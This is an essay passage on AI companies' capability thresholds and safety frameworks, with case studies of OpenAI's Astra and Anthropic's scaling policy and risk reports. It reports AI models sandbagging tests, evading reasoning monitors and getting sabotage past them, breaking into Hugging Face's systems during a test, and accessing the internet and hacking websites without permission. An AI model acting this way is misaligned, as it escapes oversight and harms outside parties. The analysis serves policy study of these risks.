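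This standard suits the tests developers have. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide a novice through laboratory work, but answering them perfectly doesn't prove that it can. Simple tests are therefore better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges.

Adding safeguards before there is proof that a model has a dangerous capability can also make sense in terms of expected loss. If the expected loss from the pandemic is $6.8 billion once the model has the capability, and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent nine-tenths of that, they are worth buying whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above about 0.8%.

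It is hard to decide how sure a developer must be to "rule out" an ability. Requiring complete certainty would make it impossible to rule out anything, but too low a standard would let a company rule out an ability with a poor test. Meeting the standard also gets more expensive as models improve, because once a model passes all the cheap tests, the developer has to pay for long studies with real people or accept the safeguards.

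Similarly, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most capable models will often need to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

### How OpenAI chooses its risks and sets its levels

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

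- *Plausible*: someone can describe a path by which the ability leads to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can track the ability closely.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new*: people couldn't cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

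These criteria resemble a severity-first rule because they set a severity floor and, above it, require only a plausible path to harm, however improbable. The floor is high enough that the $5 billion grid attack in the example register falls well below it, though the pandemic is far above it.

The other criteria exclude some severe risks. Requiring a risk to be measurable is reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can test is useless, but a risk that is hard to test can still be severe. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its main group to a second group of "research categories", partly because nobody can study their development fully without access to classified information. The company is still working out the threats and tests for this second group. It dropped mass persuasion from the framework because the topic didn't fit the criteria, and handles it through other policies.

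Three areas remain, each with two levels:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices make known weapons | Lets experts create a dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
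| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or keeps it going at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High models as those that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical models as those that could open new routes. Both need adequate safeguards before deployment, but Critical models also need them during development, because even before release someone could steal the model or it could do harm inside the company. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, and committed to halting further development until it had.

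### How Google DeepMind lets likelihood in

Google DeepMind's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The April 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The framework does not quantify either term. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower tier but objects that the two levels for weapons differ only in these undefined terms.

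Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is close to an expected-loss test that counts only very bad outcomes, but the company doesn't give a minimum. If the wording is taken literally, raising the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in a billion would count, since it adds $10,000 of expected loss. Presumably nobody applies the thresholds that way, so someone must be deciding how much additional harm is enough.

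Likelihood enters the two frameworks at different points:

| Decision | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to cover | A plausible path is enough | Areas where severe risks seem most likely to arise |
| Where to set the threshold | A meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Whether to release the model | How likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place | How likely misuse is, and how likely the safeguards are to fail |

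Google DeepMind also considers past incidents, and allows weaker safeguards for an ability if few people have tried to misuse models that have it. This is sensible for abilities that many models have had for years, but a short record without incidents is weak evidence about rare attacks, and a new ability has no record.

Both companies also take their competitors into account. If another developer's model is just as capable and poorly protected, an attacker can use that one, so releasing a second model adds little risk. This reasoning is correct for each company separately, but if two companies release equally dangerous models without safeguards, each can truthfully claim that its own model makes little difference. To limit this problem, OpenAI may relax its requirements only after confirming what the other developer has done and judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the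 overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### An evaluation of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, came first with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would have scored only 54%.

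Companies did especially poorly on *risk tolerance*, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. The evaluators wanted it stated as a probability and a severity, along with test results that would show whether the company was staying within it. Every company scored below 25% for defining one. Most used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it loosens.

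Most of the companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. The frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers, mainly weapons and cyberattacks, and a danger that isn't on the list can't trigger a capability threshold.

There are several reasons for caution about the percentages. The evaluators took their criteria from a framework that some of them had helped to propose, so a company with a different but reasonable approach could score badly. They measured written commitments, which may be better or worse than a company's practice, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Several companies, including Google DeepMind, have since changed their policies. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring, because anyone can check that the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds set no maximum probability.

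### Quantity limits at chemical plants and nuclear sites

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear sites also use thresholds that don't initially take likelihood into account. Under the EU's Seveso III directive of 2012, a site that holds 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, it must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The operator can't avoid these duties by arguing that a leak is unlikely. The operator considers likelihood later, when analysing how accidents could happen for the safety report.

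The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities in a similar way, by the radioactive material present and how far the serious effects of a release could spread if nothing reduced it. Nobody can lower a facility's category by relying on its safeguards, and the same precaution would have caught Boeing's mistake with MCAS.

Capability thresholds apply the same principle to dangerous abilities instead of dangerous substances, but abilities are much harder to measure. Two inspectors weighing the same chlorine will get about the same answer, but two teams testing the same AI model may not, because the result depends on how hard they try and which tools they give the model.

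The two kinds of threshold also create different incentives. A plant that stores less chlorine to stay below the limit becomes safer, but an AI developer can stay below a threshold by testing less thoroughly, without making the model any less dangerous.

Chemical regulators also add up partial amounts. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia has 60% of the lower limit for each. Together they make 120%, so the site is covered even though neither substance reaches its own limit. AI frameworks mostly treat each ability separately. A model just below the High level in both biology and cybersecurity crosses neither threshold, although it may be more dangerous than a model that is just above one and far below the other.

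### Catastrophic risk in American law

California's law on the most capable AI models has been in force since January 2026. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two results in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

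- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law sets a severity floor and adds a likelihood test. It doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" or give a probability for either. One lawyer could argue that a pandemic with a 1 in 10 million chance of happening is not a material risk. Another could answer that it is, because there is a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 1,000.

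The definition's list of conduct matters as much as its floor for harm. The grid attack in the example register, which would cost $5 billion, could qualify if the model carried it out almost alone and enough of that cost was property damage. If human hackers directed the model at every step, the part of the definition that covers cyberattacks wouldn't apply, even if the damage was identical. A purely severity-first rule would treat the two attacks alike.

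New York's law has the same definition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage to property. Without this exclusion, damage could easily reach $1 billion, since bad news can reduce a large company's market value by more than that in a day. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

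Both states require large developers to publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. Developers choose these thresholds themselves, and neither law sets a maximum acceptable risk. A company can face penalties for breaking its own framework. In New York, these are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties make companies' promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody can prove a violation.

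The two laws also set a quantity limit, applying only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The fullest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Computing operations are easier to count than abilities are to test, and a developer can estimate them before training begins. But they are only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. California's technology department must review the definition of covered models every year from 2027.

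### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

Unlike the American laws, the EU code covers the decision whether to continue developing or selling a model. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, judging their models against them, and basing that decision on the result, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The criteria take the form of risk tiers, which must be measurable, depend on the model's capabilities and be set in advance, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but they aren't supposed to change it just before a release to let a particular model through.

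OpenAI's response to these laws suggests that a capability threshold can be only loosely related to a severity floor. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. Yet the compliance framework's upper two tiers for biological weapons are worded almost exactly like the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. If OpenAI had calculated each threshold from the harm it wanted to prevent, the much lower floor would probably have produced a lower threshold.

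One possible explanation is that the same ability is the right warning sign for both small and large attacks, since a model that can help a novice make a weapon could lead to 50 deaths or to 50,000. But the company would then need stronger evidence about its safeguards under the lower floor, because small attacks are probably more common than large ones. In its framework for legal compliance, the company does estimate the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the residual risk.

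### The faults of capability thresholds

If a threshold is worded ambiguously, assessors can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a laboratory task without an AI model and 30% complete it with one. One assessor might call this "meaningful" help, while another, who knows how much money depends on the release, might not. A developer could prevent some of these disagreements by choosing a number before the study, such as a doubling of the success rate. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the 10-tonne threshold for chlorine in chemical safety law.

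Safeguard requirements can be just as loosely worded. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company doesn't state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. Similarly, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for undermining human control when the company "cannot rule out" that it could do so significantly, and GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that it isn't clear which tests would settle this.

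Tests may miss a model's ability if the testers don't find the right instructions, or if someone builds a better tool for the model after its release. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a test that overcomes it, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

Missing an ability in testing matters most when a company treats a good result as permission to proceed. For the dangers its framework covers, Google DeepMind deems the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the thresholds. Suppose the developer in the example uses a test that misses a fifth of the models that could help cause a pandemic, and its own model shows no sign of the ability. The chance that the model has the ability falls from 1.5% to 0.3%. The expected loss is still about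 $20 million, twice that of the fraud campaign, so the pandemic stays on the risk register.

Harm can grow while a model's capabilities stay the same, because a product spreads, safeguards weaken or criminals get organised. The fraud campaign requires only a model that writes convincing messages, which many models have been able to do for years. Privacy leaks come from mistakes, and a model that makes them less often may still leak more in total if ten times as many people use it. OpenAI partly accounts for such changes by reassessing a model when its conditions of use change significantly, for instance when customers can retrain it for their own purposes. Slower changes could still go unnoticed, so a company with capability thresholds also needs an ordinary risk register.

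### The case for testing capabilities

Still, a developer can test a capability before anyone is harmed. It can find out this week whether a model gives correct answers about growing a virus, and repeat the test on the next model. It can't run an experiment to find out how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, and it would learn how often successful attacks occur only by letting them happen.

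Early warning also gives the developer time to prepare. Better security for model weights can take months to build, so a company that waits for the first attack will be too late. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that the model has crossed it. A probability estimate could prompt the same work, but people would probably argue about it for longer, because no single test would settle the question.

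Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures has the same advantage, because it lets people check a feature of the system instead of estimating a frequency that nobody can measure. The check is less reliable for AI. An engineer can see whether a sensor has a backup, but a tester who finds no dangerous ability may have looked for it in the wrong way.

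## What happened when AI models reached capability thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached capability thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic activated its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 and declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out the highest level on its cybersecurity scale for its Astra model. Both companies changed what they did in response to these thresholds, and OpenAI did so within a day. It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough, because each company judged that itself and reported its judgement in words rather than numbers.

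### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had formed this view the night before, based on early test results and experts' assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
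| 7 August | It couldn't rule out the Critical level | Paused work on Astra that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Its framework no longer fitted its newest systems | Announced a rewrite |
| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra was at the Critical level, with adequate safeguards for release | Announced that release was near |
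| 3 September | The same | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the tests that determined whether Astra had reached the capability threshold. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

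OpenAI therefore began tightening its security 25 days before it confirmed the level. If the rule had required proof, Astra would have spent those 25 days under the old controls.

### What the threshold changed, and what an accident changed

From 7 August, OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for Astra's weights. Automated monitors began reading Astra's written reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, so security staff could interrupt anything dangerous. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and its release.

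The most drastic step was a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's most advanced training, but OpenAI attributes the pause to a different event, in which agents running on another model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI hacking test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

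The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test of capability thresholds than Astra is. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the model behind the break-in was officially less dangerous. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the break-in happened during development. The harm was also far below the framework's severity floor, so OpenAI didn't break a promise. Still, a company that relied on the threshold alone would have had no reason to watch the model.

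The effects of the threshold are hard to separate from those of the accident. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI has applied it to Astra's use of tools since 7 August, the day of the threshold announcement. OpenAI also requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for every model at least as capable as Sol. This requirement looks more like a response to the Hugging Face accident.

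OpenAI may also have done less than it originally promised. It had said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards. On 7 August it listed new controls and paused only the work that didn't yet meet them. If that list counts as specifying the safeguards, OpenAI kept its promise within a day. If not, it replaced a full halt with a partial one, although it could reply that the promise applied only once it had confirmed the Critical level.

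### The judgement that released Astra

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence came mostly from comparisons with Sol:

- In tests that used tricks to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking. Sol refused 59%.
- OpenAI recreated the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and turned off the usual safeguards. Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did.
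- OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, adds a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

These are real improvements, but they aren't enough to estimate the risk. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. That offsets only about a fivefold increase in the probability of the other steps towards harm. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so an attacker who gets past its refusals is more likely to succeed. OpenAI didn't quantify that increase in either September announcement, and without a figure nobody can calculate whether an attack with Astra's help is more or less likely than one with Sol's.

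An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of 20 attempts would work 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other filters and its monitoring for suspicious accounts should catch some of the people who keep trying. The residual risk depends partly on how many they catch, and OpenAI judged that risk without publishing a figure for it in the announcements.

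The finding that Astra never attacked the security systems has limits too. By the rule of three, no attacks in 100 trials would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to 3%, which could mean many attacks once millions of people use a model.

OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is worse than Sol in one way, because it is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, the monitors didn't detect it, and the model could sometimes get sabotage past them. This happened mostly when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra generally broke fewer security rules than Sol. But if a future model hid its abilities without instructions, the company might never learn that it had crossed a threshold.

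In its announcements, OpenAI presented the decision to release Astra as its own. Under its framework, the company's leaders make the final decision, but they aren't neutral judges of a release because they are also responsible for revenue. In August OpenAI said that government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. It announced a broader arrangement only on 16 November, more than ten weeks after the release, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organisations, including METR, are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

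OpenAI made the September decision using the definition of the Critical level in its old framework. It isn't clear whether the company has since published the promised rewrite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from research to release rather than new thresholds.

### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic acted on an unproven ability more than a year before OpenAI did so with Astra. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy required for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had been able to rule out this ability in every earlier model. It hadn't established that Opus 4 had the ability, but it could no longer rule it out.

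ASL-3 includes classifiers (AI filters) that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways round them, and better security against theft of the model. Other developers also released models with stronger safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international review of the science.

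The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters failed to cover those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The risk may have been small, since Anthropic's contractors are presumably less likely than an anonymous member of the public to want a weapon. But for 11 months the company wrongly believed that a compulsory safeguard was working everywhere it should, which shows that safeguards required by a threshold still need to be checked.

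### Why Anthropic gave up fixed promises

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a given capability level, and to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the pause in February 2026.

The main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does, so if one company stops while the others continue, it may only let the least careful developer take the lead. An analyst made a similar point about Anthropic in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), saying that if competitors slowed down and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic would most likely be first to build an AI as capable as people in general.

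The company also found that it couldn't write the rules far enough ahead, because it didn't know which tests would show that a model had crossed the next thresholds or which safeguards would then be enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, reports a third argument, that a company has an incentive to conclude its model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would mean a costly pause.

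Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has thresholds. But it separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
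| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
| AI that could sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical development work, research much stronger security, and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that covers users, thieves, employees and the models themselves |

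Anthropic acknowledges that it can't guarantee the right-hand column on its own. It now commits to publishing a *risk report* every three to six months instead of a fixed response to each threshold. Each report has to explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify the risks. If the decision to continue rests partly on the claim that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. This approval requirement is a form of escalation, but it depends on the reason for continuing rather than the severity of the harm.

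Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They argue that a broken promise to pause would have caused a public scandal, while a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release probably wouldn't. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. For example, Anthropic had promised to protect more advanced models against theft by governments, but now it recommends that protection to everyone instead.

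Williams and Freund came round to the new policy mainly because it makes Anthropic more open. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals as well as risk reports, and they think the two help make up for the lost promise to pause. Losing that promise troubled them less than it did others, partly because a footnote had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept its promise on paper and used the footnote, but Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits it won't pause. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

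Anthropic's new policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability that put Astra at OpenAI's highest level wouldn't by itself trigger anything under it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may think such attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic, a word the company reserves for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. The two developers can therefore disagree about whether an ability needs a threshold before either has tested for it.

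### A risk report written in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second in the series, came out on 14 August and assessed the company's models as of 15 July. They included an internal one, "Model 2", that Anthropic didn't plan to release. Much of its argument concerns *misalignment*, in which a model acts in ways that its developer didn't intend and would object to. The report divides the danger into several kinds of misalignment and splits each into three factors:

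expected harm = P(the misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is an expected-loss calculation that uses words instead of numbers. It is "very unlikely" that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment that shows up in many situations. If it has, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm.

Likelihoods expressed in words can't be multiplied, and people interpret them differently. Suppose two readers both take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, so that 40% of the harm gets through, but one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and the other 5%. For a harm of $10 trillion, as in the example register, the first calculates an expected loss of $4 billion and the second $200 billion. They could agree with every sentence in the report, and their estimates of the risk could still differ by a factor of 50.

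Verbal ratings can still move in a useful direction. Axios reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explains that the separate claims behind the rating still added up to "very low". Anthropic rightly chose the higher rating because it had become less sure of those claims.

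The rating for automated research was also "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, noted that Anthropic had become less confident in that rating. The models had become so good at Anthropic's most concrete tests that the tests no longer measured improvements.

Mowshowitz doubts the argument that Anthropic would notice serious misalignment. In one of the company's tests, a model had open access to the internet 141,006 times when it shouldn't have, and on three occasions it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's opinion of the company still improved slightly, because it disclosed a good deal of alarming information that it could have withheld.

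Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its reports are more than publicity. In February the company argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument didn't adequately support that conclusion. But the reviewers work under restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their assessment only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't do so or redact anything.

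### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks of the business. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
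| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the final statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, it had published the system card, or safety document, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said there that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

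The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had changed the threshold in July. The February version applied to a single model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The July version can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The second doesn't require any existing model to be especially capable.

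Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If models used to become nine times as powerful each year, by a measure that combines better methods and more computing, the doubled rate would make them 9 × 9, or 81, times as powerful each year.

That is difficult to measure, and the August estimate was very close to the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

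The estimate of 1.97 has a sizeable margin of error, so on speed alone, the threshold is about as likely as not to have been crossed. The outcome therefore depends on the burden of proof. For biological weapons in 2025, Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out the ability. But it considers the research threshold met only if it determines that one of the two conditions holds, so in August, with the same kind of doubt, it did not treat the threshold as crossed.

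METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. AI probably accounted for much of the increase. The plausible range for the speedup was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The threshold falls well inside that range.

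Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the unpublished evidence. The post also makes the threshold look like a late warning. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so doubling its overall pace takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra roughly estimates that they would have to work about ten times as fast.

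This is a good argument for letting a company act on its expectations. A test result reflects research that has already happened, and by the time a trend is obvious, the faster research has been going on for months. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic used its forecasts to declare the threshold met, but another company could use a hidden forecast of modest progress to avoid declaring that it had met a threshold.

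Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. It plans to do the work in the last row of the policy table and report on it, with outside review, and in November it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the old policy, an earlier threshold for automated research would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic might have made the same declaration under the old policy, but the timing fits the argument about incentives, since the company declared its most demanding threshold met nine months after it removed the most burdensome consequence of meeting one.

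### Reading the two records

Mowshowitz, writing before Astra's release, takes the companies' rules "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way round it. The company would probably treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. In Mowshowitz's view, both companies have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when, but have based them on their judgement at the time rather than on the rules.

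That should worry anyone who values thresholds because they settle the argument before a product is waiting to ship. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework 11 days after Astra triggered it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would write only weak ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so while a decision is pending. The argument for the companies is that they wrote the early rules with little idea of what the models would be like, and shouldn't have to keep following a rule that turns out to be bad.

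OpenAI delayed a major product and accepted a large computing bill, and Anthropic put safeguards on a model that it hadn't shown to be dangerous. These actions contradict the most cynical view, that thresholds have no effect in practice, but the records can't establish how much of this the thresholds caused. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in whatever its framework required, and nobody can test what would have happened in August 2026 without the framework.

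They also can't show that the safeguards work against catastrophes. A catastrophe-free first three months for Astra would rule out only a monthly probability of catastrophe above about 63%.

Of at least twelve developers with similar policies, only Anthropic and OpenAI published enough to examine. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own filters, and OpenAI published the evidence that its monitors can miss things. A developer that tested its models less thoroughly would have fewer threshold crossings and problems to report, so its record would look better than theirs.

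## When severity should override expected value

OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted a small remaining risk of catastrophe without putting a figure on it. A figure wouldn't have settled whether the risk was acceptable, because people who agree on a probability can still disagree about how much a very unlikely disaster should count. Under expected loss, a harm counts the same as one that is a thousand times as bad and a thousand times less likely. Some economists and philosophers think this can give very unlikely disasters too much weight, and others think it gives them too little.

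### The dismal theorem

In some calculations, the tail outweighs everything else. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result of this kind, the "dismal theorem". It concerns how much a society should give up now to have one more unit of consumption in a future that climate change may have ruined:

value of one more unit = β × the average of C^(−η)

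Here C is future consumption as a fraction of today's, η measures how strongly people dislike risk, and β is a discount for waiting. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value for η. At that value, an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves.

The theorem assumes that this value grows without limit as people get poorer, and that nothing known in advance limits how poor they could get. It also assumes that analysts don't know the spread of possible outcomes and have to infer it from a limited number of observations.

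That last assumption makes the average infinite. If analysts knew the spread, and the growth of consumption followed a bell curve, extreme poverty would become improbable faster than an extra unit of consumption became valuable, and the average would be finite. Because they don't know the spread, they have to average over many possible bell curves, including some very wide ones. This produces a fatter tail, where the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. Suppose it falls with the tenth power of the number of times consumption halves. Going from 10 halvings to 20 then makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but makes an extra unit about a million times as valuable. Further out in the tail, each step adds more to the average. More observations raise the power, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

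Strictly, it is the value of an extra unit that becomes infinite. The loss itself can't exceed everything people have.

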